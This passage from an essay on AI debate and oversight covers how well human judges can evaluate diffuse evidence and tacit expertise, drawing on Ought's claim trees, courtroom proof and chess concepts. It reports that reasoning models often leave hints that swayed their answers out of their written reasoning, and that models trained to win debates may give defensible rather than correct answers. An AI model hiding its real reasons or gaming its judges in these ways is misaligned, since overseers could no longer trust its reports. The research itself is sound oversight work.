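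The figures overstate how well the method worked. The team chose the percentile and threshold for each row after seeing the data, to accept the most true claims while keeping precision above 80%. For the full trees, they chose the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23%, so one sceptical judge could cause a step to be rejected. At the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, precision fell to 0.60 and accuracy to 0.59. At the median and a threshold of 75%, accuracy was 0.55, compared with 0.51 for rejecting every claim. Eleven accepted claims are also very few. Ten were true, which is compatible with an underlying precision anywhere from about 59% to nearly 100%.

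The settings mattered so much because the judges disagreed widely about the same steps. The judges also tended to believe what they read. Their average rating for most steps was above 50%, even when the expert knew the claim was false. Ought calls the method brittle, even for arguments of one to five steps. The experts were Ought employees, who knew the experiment's purpose and had instructions to choose claims that suited two-level trees, so the method might have done worse on other claims.

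### Praise that no sentence contains

To find out what went wrong, Ought looked at the trees using the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. With those settings, the method rejected twelve true claims and accepted nine false ones.

One of the reviews describes a film about Ruth, a decent woman who keeps meeting rude and hostile people. She deals with an old racist at the nursing home where she works and gets stuck in traffic near a truck that spews smoke, and a stranger in a bar spoils the plot of her new book. No single sentence in the paragraph gives much evidence of the film's quality, but the paragraph as a whole is favourable. An expert would struggle to show this with two or three short quotations, because each would report only a misfortune.

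Indirect or ambiguous evidence of this kind contributed to six of the twelve wrong rejections. Mistakes by the people who wrote the claims and trees contributed to eight, and some trees had both problems. The experiment shows that diffuse evidence can make a small tree fail, but it gives only a rough idea of how often this happens.

Missing context also made some false claims look true. One such claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which suggests teenagers. The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, but the clues, such as a mention that one of them had graduated from college, were scattered through the review. Ought found many claims like this, which looked more than 60% likely from a short quotation but less than 10% likely to somebody who had read the whole text. Sometimes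 a slightly longer quotation would have corrected the mistake, but in other cases the evidence against the claim was spread over the entire review.

Another false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims covered the film's politics, its politically charged reception, and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading. But the reviewer was excited because of the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges missed the gap between the subclaims and the conclusion. The expert writing the rebuttal couldn't point it out, because rebuttals had to be quotations, and a quotation from a review can't show what someone else's argument left out.

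Judges overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine wrong acceptances. A debater allowed to speak freely could have exposed the gap in the argument about China in one sentence, so that failure is evidence against the experiment's format more than against decomposition. Ought proposed letting people make rebuttals as claims, which could then have their own quotations and rebuttals. This would help less in the case of the activists, because the opponent would still have to convey the tone of a whole review. It wouldn't help at all with the claim about Ruth, which is true but hard to support.

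### Larger trees and larger leaves

Ought expected larger trees to have room for such nuances. It thought judges should be able to reliably settle many more claims with five-level trees than with two-level trees, and hoped that people could eventually judge claims about entire collections of books this way. The experiment gives little support for this, since it did not show that two levels work better than one, even though some judges of the two-level trees saw more text, which should have given them an advantage.

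A larger tree might well help with Ruth. The expert could add subclaims that the reviewer sympathises with her, that the reviewer expects readers to recognise her troubles, and that critics who write about a character this way usually like the film. A judge could test the last subclaim against other reviews.

But when every step has to pass, a larger tree has more places to fail. The full trees in the experiment had about four steps. If every claim has three subclaims, a tree with five levels has 121. If judges pass 95% of sound steps, a true claim survives a four-step tree 81% of the time and a 121-step tree about 0.2% of the time. To get back to 81%, the judges would have to pass 99.8% of sound steps, and the judges in the experiment were far less reliable than that. Debate avoids this multiplication by following a single path through the tree. The opponent then has to choose a branch to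 attack, and when a hundred details each add a little support, there may be no single branch that would decide the whole case.

Letting the judge read more text at the end of a debate may be a better remedy than splitting the argument into more subclaims. Anyone can read the paragraph about Ruth in under a minute and see that it is favourable. Ought limited its judges to a few hundred characters because it wanted to test decomposition under tight limits, but a debate could end with the judge reading the whole paragraph. Evidence spread across a passage is therefore no obstacle as long as the passage is short enough for the judge to read.

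A judge can't easily check a short justification when the evidence is too large to fit in it. Suppose the question is whether a company's managers tolerated fraud, and the evidence is the tone of 10,000 emails. One debater can summarise the emails, the other can say the summary is unfair, and both can quote emails that support their view. To settle the dispute, the judge needs to know what the emails are like on the whole, which is roughly the question the debate began with. Reading a random sample of fifty would help if the tone shows in single emails, but the judge could miss it that way if it shows only in how people's replies changed over two years.

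### Stories and elements in court

Courts regularly decide cases on evidence from dozens of witnesses and documents, and scholars disagree about whether a verdict should rest on that evidence as a whole or on its individual parts.

The psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie, who studied mock jurors in the 1980s and early 1990s, found that jurors build a story that explains the evidence and then look for the verdict that fits it best, rather than weighing each piece of evidence separately and adding up the results. In one experiment, people were given the same evidence in different orders. They were much more likely to convict when the prosecution's evidence followed the order of events and the defence's came witness by witness than when the two arrangements were swapped. Stories let jurors use details that mean little in isolation, but they also give an advantage to the side whose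 evidence is easier to turn into a story, whether or not that story is true.

The law divides a case into elements and requires proof of each one. Suppose a town keeps a bridge open, it collapses under a lorry, and the driver sues. The driver has to prove that the town was careless and that its carelessness caused the collapse. The usual standard in a civil case is that each element must be more likely than not. If the jury thinks each is 70% likely, both meet the standard. But if the elements are independent, the chance that both are true is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the driver wins with a case that is more likely to be false than true. Legal scholars call this the conjunction problem. A third independent element at 70% would lower the chance to 34%.

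The elements of a real case are rarely independent. An ignored warning about a rusty girder makes it more likely both that the town was careless and that rust caused the collapse. If two elements are each 70% likely, the chance that both are true can be anywhere from 40% to 70%, depending on how they are related. A jury that considers each element alone cannot tell where in that range the case falls.

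Ought's rule for claim trees has the same weakness. Five steps that are each 70% likely to hold would all pass a 50% threshold, although the chance that all five hold is only 17% if they are independent. Multiplying the probabilities would fix this, but then almost no long argument could pass.

The legal scholars Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo think the difficulty comes from treating proof as a matter of separate probabilities. On their theory of relative plausibility, a court compares the explanations that the parties offer. The better explanation should win a civil case, but a criminal court should convict only if there is a plausible explanation in which the defendant is guilty and none in which the defendant is innocent. In the bridge case, the court would compare the driver's claim that the town ignored its inspector and rust brought the bridge down with the town's claim that an overloaded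 lorry struck a support. The town's account also has several parts that must all be true, so multiplying probabilities lowers the probability of both accounts.

Comparing the two accounts can also favor one that is probably false. For example, the driver wins if the driver's account is 30% likely and the town's is 20% likely. The town can protect itself by offering several innocent explanations, but the verdict then depends partly on how many its lawyers think of.

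There is also a good case for proof by elements. Extra detail can make a story more convincing, even though each added detail makes the whole story less likely to be true. A moving story about an ignored inspector and an injured driver can also make a jury forget to ask whether the rusty girder was the one that failed. If causation is a separate element, someone has to ask that question. The losing side also learns which part of its case fell short, and an appeal court can review that part without hearing all the witnesses again.

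In the argument about the film in China, the subclaims formed a convincing story with an essential part missing, which is the mistake that elements are meant to prevent. The judges checked the argument in pieces and still missed the gap, because nobody had made the missing part a separate question. Courts have an advantage because legislators and earlier courts have already decided what the elements of carelessness or theft are. Most judgments about a large body of material, such as whether a company tolerated fraud or why a government fell, have no such list.

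Pennington and Hastie's jurors combined the two approaches by building a story from all the evidence and then comparing it with the legal definitions of the possible verdicts. A debate could work similarly if the judge compared two complete accounts and either debater could demand support for a particular part. This would catch missing parts, but the judge would still choose between the accounts by an overall impression that the judge can't check.

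### Competing hypotheses

The Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a procedure widely taught to intelligence analysts, also combines comparison with separate checks. An analyst lists every possible explanation across the top of a table and every piece of evidence down the side, then rates how well each piece fits each explanation. Richards Heuer, who had worked at the CIA, designed the method to stop analysts from seeking support for the explanation they already believed, so they count only the evidence against each explanation and choose the one with the least.

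This rule throws away a lot of information. Suppose eleven pieces of evidence strongly support one explanation and a twelfth counts strongly against it, so it scores −2. For another explanation, eleven pieces are neutral and one counts weakly against it, so it scores −1. The second explanation wins although nothing supports it. Filling in the table cell by cell also gives the analyst no place to record that two pieces of evidence depend on each other.

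Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, tested the method on 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of about 14 months' experience. They randomly assigned half the analysts to learn and use it, and let the others work however they liked and learn it afterwards. All 50 had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The analysts knew twelve facts about him (such as which languages he spoke), how common each characteristic was in each tribe, and what share of the region's population belonged to each tribe.

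If the twelve facts are independent, the most likely answer is the Conda tribe, at 46%. The method made almost no difference to how many analysts got this right:

| | Used the method | Did not use it |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Identified all twelve facts as relevant | 92% | 68% |
| Took account of how informative the facts were | 80% | 32% |
| Used the sizes of the tribes | 12% | 52% |
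| Reached a conclusion that matched their own earlier ratings | 64% | 100% |

The last figure in the right-hand column covers only the 16 analysts whose notes allowed the comparison. Analysts who used the method examined the individual facts more thoroughly but lost this advantage when they combined them. Ignoring the sizes of the tribes was an especially serious mistake, because the twelve facts fit the small Acanda tribe about as well as they fit Conda. Conda is the better answer because it has six times as many people as Acanda.

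Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed the central rule of relying on inconsistent evidence alone, while 19 added up the evidence on both sides. Dhami and colleagues consider adding up both sides an improvement on the official procedure because it keeps relevant information. The trial is therefore better evidence of what happens when people learn the method than of what would happen if they followed it exactly.

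The same analysts also filled in a questionnaire, and the team published those results separately in 2018. The probabilities they gave to the four tribes should have added up to 100%, but the average total was 177% among analysts who used the method and 154% among the rest. When the same people judged only whether the man belonged to a hostile or a friendly tribe, the totals were 95% and 98% respectively, so splitting two possibilities into four made the total much too large. A supervisor who adds up a person's judgments about the parts of a question may get a very different answer from one who asks the same person about the whole.

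Answers to the questionnaire also confirmed that the method helped analysts judge individual facts. Their ratings of how useful each fact was had an average correlation of 0.68 with its actual usefulness if they used the method, and 0.17 if they didn't. But their probabilities for the tribes were off by an average of 26 percentage points with the method and 21 without it, a difference small enough to be chance. Rescaling every analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100% reduced the average error by 35%.

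Splitting up evidence can still work. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, also takes the twelve facts one at a time, and it gives the right answer because it combines them correctly. But the puzzle supplied a number for every fact and every tribe, while an analyst reading intercepted messages has to estimate those numbers, and the meaning of one message may depend on the others. Dhami and colleagues doubt that a method that doesn't help with a tidy puzzle would help with messier problems, though they recommend testing it on a wider range of tasks.

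*Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2021) reports a trial of the method on evidence in a criminal case. The method had no bias towards guilt to correct, because participants in both conditions preferred questions that might clear the suspect and gave more weight to evidence that did. Participants also seem to have applied the method incorrectly, so the trial can't show whether it would help when used properly.

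### Judges who read the whole debate

In an ordinary debate, the judge sees every statement and can form an impression of the whole exchange. Two experiments from October 2026 tested how well people do this.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 participants on little-known developments in science and technology. In the main experiment, each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two AI systems, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The share of people who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group, people questioned a single AI adviser that defended one of the statements, sometimes the false one. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

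The gain from debate partly reflects where each group started. People in the debate group began below the 50% expected from guessing, so they had more room to improve. They improved by about 16 points and finished about nine points above the comparison group. Combining verdicts helped more. When Carro and colleagues grouped the judges and counted each group's votes, giving more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Accuracy did not improve when people discussed the debate with each other afterwards. It was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

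These results are encouraging for debate, but the questions did not depend on thinly spread evidence. Someone who believes that supersonic aircraft never existed can drop that belief after learning of one that did. Carro and colleagues call their task structurally simple because it is hard only in that the subjects are unfamiliar, and it doesn't require many steps of reasoning.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the problem by using detective stories, where a judge has to weigh many clues. In each debate, two AI systems argued over one of four stories with known solutions, one accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Neither could invent facts. In 64 of the 68 debates, one side used a persuasive trick: returning to information the judge had seen early on, making longer speeches, using logical fallacies,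 or adding professional jargon. Each of 369 participants read one debate, without the story, and said which suspect they thought was guilty.

The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Either side could use them, so they helped the wrong answer as well as the right one. The estimates for the four tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone. Liu and colleagues had screened the debates, keeping a trick only if it changed the verdict of at least one of six language models and pushed none of them the other way. Unscreened tricks might have less effect.

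Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. Speaking order may have a large effect, but some of the difference could come from how hard the stories were. Every debate about a given story used the same order, so each percentage comes from a different pair of stories.

Only 30% of people could say afterwards which side had used a trick. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, so noticing the trick seemed to protect them. Liu and colleagues suggest that judges might do better if they had to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to objections separately before reaching a verdict, citing similar checklists for judges in court. They have not tested this in debates. Separate assessments would bring back some of the piece-by-piece checking that Ought had trouble with, though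 each judge would still see the rest of the argument.

Recent work on debate as a training signal does not answer the question about diffuse evidence, because it uses tasks with known answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on code and logic puzzles.

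People's explanations of their verdicts on the detective stories suggest that concentrated evidence is easier to judge. Participants who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on other considerations, such as motive or opportunity. Participants chose what to focus on, so those who chose physical evidence may simply have been better at the task. But if physical evidence did help them, a judge may do well when one object decides the case and much worse when the answer depends on how all the witnesses' statements fit together.

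## Tacit expertise

A judge who has all the evidence may still not see what an expert sees in it. For example, an official at a bridge can hear the same clatter as an inspector and learn nothing from it. The inspector is relying on tacit knowledge, which shows in a person's judgments but can't be fully put into words by that person.

The philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the idea its best-known form in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), where he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a familiar face in a crowd, for example, but usually can't say how. Polanyi acknowledged that witnesses could communicate a face to the police by putting together a likeness from pictures of noses, mouths and other features. But he argued that they still couldn't say how they matched the pictures to the face they remembered.

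The witness could therefore put some of the unsaid knowledge into words, but not all of it. Debate can handle the rest only if the judge has it too.

People who study experts sometimes find a formula that predicts well, a teachable concept, or a justification that a layperson can check in the case at hand. A debate needs the justification, because a formula can be accurate on average without giving anyone a reason to believe its prediction in a particular case, and a concept may take months to learn.

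### Fire commanders and nurses

In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues studied how fire crew commanders make decisions under time pressure. According to *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), the commanders usually thought of only one option, although the researchers had expected them to compare two. That option came to mind because the fire resembled others the commanders had seen or imagined over more than a decade. They pictured themselves carrying it out and went ahead if it seemed to work. If they saw a problem, they changed the plan, and they moved on to another option only if they couldn't fix the first.

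The picturing is the part of the decision that most resembles an argument. A commander might say that a crew on the back stairs will be out before the fire reaches the landing, and a debater could challenge that claim. But the commander's sense of how fast the fire will spread also comes from experience, so splitting the decision leaves the layperson with a smaller judgment that they are no better able to make.

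Other researchers had more success with nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit. Some nurses there could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how. The researchers took them through particular incidents, using a structured interview method called cognitive task analysis, and identified a range of cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. In a later study, researchers confirmed the findings with nurses from another hospital and turned them into a training programme for new nurses.

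Much of what the nurses knew was therefore unsaid but could be put into words and taught. It is less clear whether a layperson could use the cues to check a diagnosis. A few cues were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a judge relying on common sense might draw the wrong conclusion when an honest debater described one. The debater would have to establish what the cue means in newborns, and the evidence for that comes from observations of a large number of babies.

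### When an intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of judgment, while Klein had mostly studied experts who got things right. They expected to disagree about intuition but found that they mostly agreed. Both accept Herbert Simon's account of intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back information stored in memory, and that information provides the answer. Harth's unsplittable mental operations fit this description well.

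Kahneman and Klein conclude that an intuition is skilled only if the environment is regular enough to contain valid cues and the person has had enough opportunity to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe broad agreement since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify.

The official at the bridge can check these conditions. She can ask whether cracked welds change the sound of a bridge, and whether anyone opened the joints soon after the inspector's earlier alarms and told him what they found. She might be able to settle the first question by consulting an engineer and the second by looking through the records.

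A good record alone would be weaker evidence. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about a physician in the early twentieth century who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, without washing his hands between patients. His record would have looked remarkably accurate, but his predictions came true because he was spreading the disease.

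Professionals can also be skilled at some parts of their job and not others. Auditors, for example, may be good with hard figures such as the money a company's customers owe it, but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein believe that such uneven skill is normal, and that both professionals and the people watching them have difficulty seeing where the skill ends. The expert's confidence doesn't help much, because people tend to feel confident when their information is consistent, and flimsy, repetitive evidence can therefore make them very sure.

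Kahneman and Klein also say that valid cues must be specifiable, at least in principle, even if the person who relies on them doesn't know what they are. If so, every trustworthy intuition can in principle be at least partly put into words. But a full specification could be enormous. Chess masters are thought to know between 50,000 and 100,000 patterns, which strong players need about a decade of serious play to learn.

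A debate about one chess position wouldn't need all of these patterns, and might need only a few. Kahneman and Klein say that Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov saw patterns that other grandmasters couldn't find alone, but that those grandmasters could recognise that the intuition was right when somebody led them through it. Debate is supposed to lead a judge through an argument in a similar way. However, the grandmasters already had most of the other patterns.

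### One minute of instruction

Chick sexing is a common example of knowledge that nobody can state. Hatcheries want to separate male chicks from females on the day they hatch, when the sexes look almost identical. Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, reports that experts often claim to have no idea how they decide. They look at a chick's rear end and see that it is male or female.

Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, tried to find out what the experts were seeing. They interviewed a man who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years and asked him to circle the part that mattered for telling the sex in 18 published pictures. In each he circled a bump about the size of a pinhead. They compared the bumps and found that they were generally round in males and pointed or flat in females. When they showed the man a sketch of the difference, he agreed with it.

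They put this on one page, with drawings, which took about a minute to read, and gave it to people who had never sexed a chick. The table compares the novices' scores with those of five professionals who had done the job full time for an average of 24 years. The last column gives the scores adjusted for how common each type of chick is in commercial flocks.

| Group | Correct on the 18 pictures | Correct after adjusting for how common each type is |
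|---|---|---|
| Novices before the instruction | 60.5% | 65.3% |
| Novices after the instruction | 84% | 89.8% |
| Professionals | 72% | 84.1% |

Another group repeated the test without reading the page, and their accuracy fell from 59.0% to 54.1%, so the novices did not improve just because they saw the pictures twice. After the instruction, the novices also tended to struggle with the same pictures as the professionals. The correlation between the two groups' scores on each picture rose from 0.21 to 0.82.

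Biederman and Shiffrar consider it highly unlikely that their novices, after a minute of reading, could match professionals at work. The five professionals estimated that, at their best, they were right 99.4% of the time at 960 birds an hour. The test also differed from the job, because the pictures showed mostly rare and difficult types, and a professional with a live chick can press gently on the bump to see its shape. Biederman and Shiffrar had also found the rule by studying the pictures they then used in the test, so it might do less well on new ones.

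The last few percentage points of accuracy matter in this job. In the 1960s one hatchery paid sexers one cent for each bird they sexed correctly and charged them 35 cents for each mistake. A sexer had to be right more than 97.2% of the time to earn anything, and one who was right 90% of the time would have lost about 2.6 cents per bird.

The professionals said they had reached 95% accuracy in about two and a half months but took between two and six years to reach their best. They spent most of that extra time learning rare types. In some of these, the difference between round and flat isn't visible, and a sexer has to recognise the type and know which feature matters for it. Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that an album of rare types would make learning them much faster. Much of the sexers' skill had stayed unstated because nobody had drawn what they looked for. None of them remembered seeing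 even a simple diagram during training, because they had learned by sorting live birds while an expert checked the results.

The experiment produced a concept that people can teach. For ordinary chicks, the concept also comes close to providing a justification that a layperson can check. A debater could say that a chick is male because its bump is round, and a judge who had read the page could look at the bump. The judge would have to accept that round bumps mean males, but that claim is easy to test by cutting chicks open and looking at their sex organs, as sexers did when they disagreed about a bird.

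Few kinds of expertise will turn out to depend so heavily on one visible difference. Biederman and Shiffrar looked for a contrast that stays the same from almost any viewpoint, such as the difference between a bulge and a hollow. They acknowledge that some tasks may have no such contrast, and that people would then have to compare many cues at once. The inspector might be responding to a single feature of the clatter that nobody has described, or to many features that matter only in combination, and the official can't tell which from the inspector's failure to explain himself.

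### Formulas that match or beat experts

A formula can sometimes replace an expert even when nobody has worked out what the expert sees. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared predictions by people, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The predicted outcomes included success at college and violent behaviour. The formulas used only part of the information the psychologists had, but they were more accurate in almost every study.

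William Grove and colleagues collected 136 such comparisons in 2000, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology. The formula did better in 63, people did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* describes formulas as almost always equal to or better than people. According to lecture notes from the University of Minnesota, the only consistent feature of the eight exceptions was that the people had more data than the formula.

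This is partly because people are inconsistent. In a 1970 study, Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians use personality test scores to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he built a formula that predicted the clinician's judgments from the test's 11 scales. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Each formula only approximated how its clinician weighed the scales, so it must have been more accurate because it applied the same weights every time. This means that some of what looked like subtle judgment in the clinicians was random variation in how they weighed the scales.

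The weights may not matter much either. In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that even formulas that weight every factor equally often predict better than experts. Someone still has to choose the factors and know whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Much of experts' useful knowledge may therefore be knowing what to look at, which is much easier to write down than a feeling about a whole case.

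None of this makes experts useless. Kahneman and Klein point out that the tasks in these comparisons were generally noisy or very complex, and that the formulas were often wrong too. The studies don't show people overlooking strong cues that a formula found. Formulas tend to outperform people where the cues are weak, because statistics can detect weak patterns and a formula applies them consistently. A formula also needs a suitable list of factors, a reliably measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, and conditions that won't change soon. A town could build one for bridge inspections if it had thousands of inspection records.

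The studies show that a formula can predict well, which is different from justifying a particular decision. *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* includes a remark that formulas for predicting risk are more explicit and public than the decisions of court judges, and therefore easier to control and improve, even if they are no fairer or more accurate. If a formula gives a borrower a 30% chance of default, for example, a judge can check that the clerk entered the right income and did the sum correctly. But these checks don't show whether this borrower is like the earlier borrowers who had the same score.

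In Meehl's example of an exceptional case, a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, but the professor has just broken a leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula. Debate could help in such cases, since the supervisor could start from the formula's prediction and let the debaters argue about whether the case is an exception. The judge can check whether a leg is in a cast more easily than whether someone's feeling about a borrower is right. A supervisor who accepted exceptions based on such feelings would soon be back to relying on unaided judgment.

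### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

AI systems also have skills that nobody has put into words. The program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became better than any human player. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could accurately recover many human chess concepts from its neural network. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that chess players didn't already have.

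When AlphaZero considers a position, it searches through possible continuations, and its network turns each position along the way into a long list of numbers. Write z⁺ₜ for the list after t moves of the best continuation, and z⁻ₜ for the list after t moves of a worse one. Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a list of weights, v, and find it by solving

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

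The dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results to get a score for how strongly the concept is present. The concept therefore has to score at least as high throughout the best continuation as it does throughout the worse one. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the weights, and keeping it small leaves out numbers that don't matter. For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed.

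The team then discarded most of the concepts this produced. They kept a concept only if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones, and if another AI system got better at similar positions after studying examples of it. They made puzzles from positions that illustrated each remaining concept.

In one of these positions, most players would keep attacking the black king with a rook. AlphaZero moves its queen back and starts regrouping its pieces on the other side of the board. This eases the pressure on the king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues say such concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying them.

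They taught the concepts without labels. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried more. The team had published the scores in an earlier version of the work, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*:

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying AlphaZero's moves | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
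| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, but each saw only 36 to 48 puzzles in total. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, and the fourth grandmaster's gain was equivalent to about one extra correct answer in sixteen. There was no untaught group for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from practice or from easier puzzles at the end.

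If the improvement is real, people can learn a concept from a machine without anyone stating it. This is encouraging for a developer who wants better judges, because knowledge that nobody can put into words may still be teachable. But teaching it this way is demanding. The players were among the best in the world, and after the lesson they still missed AlphaZero's move more than half the time on average.

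The experiment doesn't provide a justification that a layperson could check. A debater defending the queen move could answer each of the opponent's suggestions with concrete moves, and if those moves soon led to checkmate, a beginner could see who was right. But the queen move is part of a slow plan that doesn't lead to a quick checkmate. After ten moves the debaters would still be arguing about whose position was more promising, and a beginner couldn't judge which side was right.

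Systems may not become easier to learn from as they become more capable. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied another model that plays at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers. In the deeper layers, which drive its strong play, accuracy fell to 50–65%. This is one model of one game, but it suggests that the knowledge a judge most needs explained may be the least like what the judge already knows.

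### What happens when people have to give reasons

Asking people for reasons can produce silence or a poor explanation, and it can also change their judgment. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 students rate brands of strawberry jam and compared their ratings with those of experts. Students who first analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with the experts than students who didn't. In a classroom version by Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel, the comparison group writes about why they chose their college major, so that everyone spends time giving reasons for something. The experimenters throw these answers away, and people then rate the jams anonymously, so nobody has to defend a rating.

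A second experiment, in which 243 students chose college courses, is closer to decomposition. Some students analysed their reasons, and others rated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than the choices of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler's explanation is that people concentrate on reasons that are easy to put into words, which may not be the ones that matter most. Rating every attribute can make the options seem more alike than they are.

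In a follow-up, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) let students choose a poster to take home. Those who had to think about their reasons were less satisfied with their posters a few weeks later. This result makes it harder to object that the students' tastes simply differed from the experts', but it isn't independent confirmation, since it comes largely from the same group of researchers.

This area of research calls for caution. Newell and Shanks (2014) critically reviewed the evidence that unconscious influences shape people's decisions, and Dewey, in *Balancing the evidential scales for the mental unconscious*, reports their later argument that much of this evidence fails to replicate. They dispute the broad claim that unconscious processes explain much of human judgment. The jam result could hold even if that claim is false, because it requires only that people sometimes give weight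 to the wrong reasons when they have to name some. However, the students were not experts, and an experienced inspector may be less likely to abandon a correct judgment when asked for reasons.

A supervisor can guard against the effect by recording the expert's judgment before asking for any reasons. Debate has a similar safeguard when each debater must commit to an answer at the start. Committing first protects a single judgment, but it doesn't protect a system in training. If the developer keeps rewarding answers that win debates, the system may learn to choose a defensible answer over a better one that it can't defend.

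*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, a 2024 paper from OpenAI, found a loss of this kind. Kirchner and colleagues trained a language model on school mathematics problems. When they rewarded only correct answers, the solutions became harder for people to check. When they also rewarded solutions that a weaker model could verify, people checked them more accurately, but the model's accuracy improved only about half as much as when they rewarded only correct answers. Current systems solve such problems easily, so we can't infer much about them from the size of the loss in 2024. Kenton and colleagues also used mathematics in their debate training, so their results can't show how large the loss would be for a judgment like the inspector's.

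A developer could try to avoid the loss of accuracy by training one model to solve problems accurately and another to rewrite its solutions for the judge. This is promising in mathematics, because a correct answer should have a proof that the second model can look for. A decision based on tacit expertise may have no short argument behind it, and a model rewarded for convincing the judge might then make one up.

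### Stated reasons and real causes

The reasoning that a language model writes before answering can leave out something that influenced the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favours one of the answers. When the hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

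The research organisation METR ran similar tests later that year with hints too complicated to use without some working. The written reasoning then nearly always showed that the model had used the hint. A model can act on a professor's opinion without writing anything down, but it may need to write out a calculation. Newer models have since replaced those used in both tests, so the percentages may have changed. The difference between the results still matters for tacit expertise, because a model can also recognise a pattern without writing anything down. Its stated reasons may therefore be least reliable where a judge has no other way to follow its reasoning.

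This hardly matters for a complete argument such as the load calculation. But experts whose knowledge is tacit usually give reasons that don't establish the conclusion on their own, so the listener has to trust them for the rest. When the inspector mentions the clatter and the shaking handrail, the official assumes that these are what alarmed him and that he has learned what they mean. If he was reacting to something else, his experience gives her no reason to think that a late clatter is dangerous.

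She can still use what he said. His reasons are claims about bridges as well as about himself, so she can check the old inspection files to see whether joints that clattered late had cracked welds more often than other joints. If they did, she has learned something that is true whether or not he noticed the clatter. If they didn't, he may still be right about this bridge, but his explanation gives her no reason to think so.

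## Forecasts

The official can use the completed inspections in her files to find out whether late clatters were associated with cracked welds. But she has to decide now whether to close this bridge, before she can know whether it will fail in the next ten years.

Even the outcome may not show whether a forecast was good. If a forecaster gives a bridge a 10% chance of failing and it fails, the forecaster may have been careless or may have been right about the chance. The judge has to check the probability but can't measure it directly.

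A judge can check some of what goes into a forecast. Suppose an official is judging a forecast of whether a girder bridge will fail within ten years. Of the region's 400 girder bridges, 12 (3%) failed within ten years of an inspection. Of the 20 with badly thinned flanges, 3 (15%) did. The official can verify both counts, but she can't determine from them which rate to use. The smaller group is more like her bridge, but 3 failures in 20 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 38%.

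### Six conditions in a row

When an event has few precedents, forecasters often list conditions that must all hold for it to happen, estimate each one, and multiply. For three conditions the formula is

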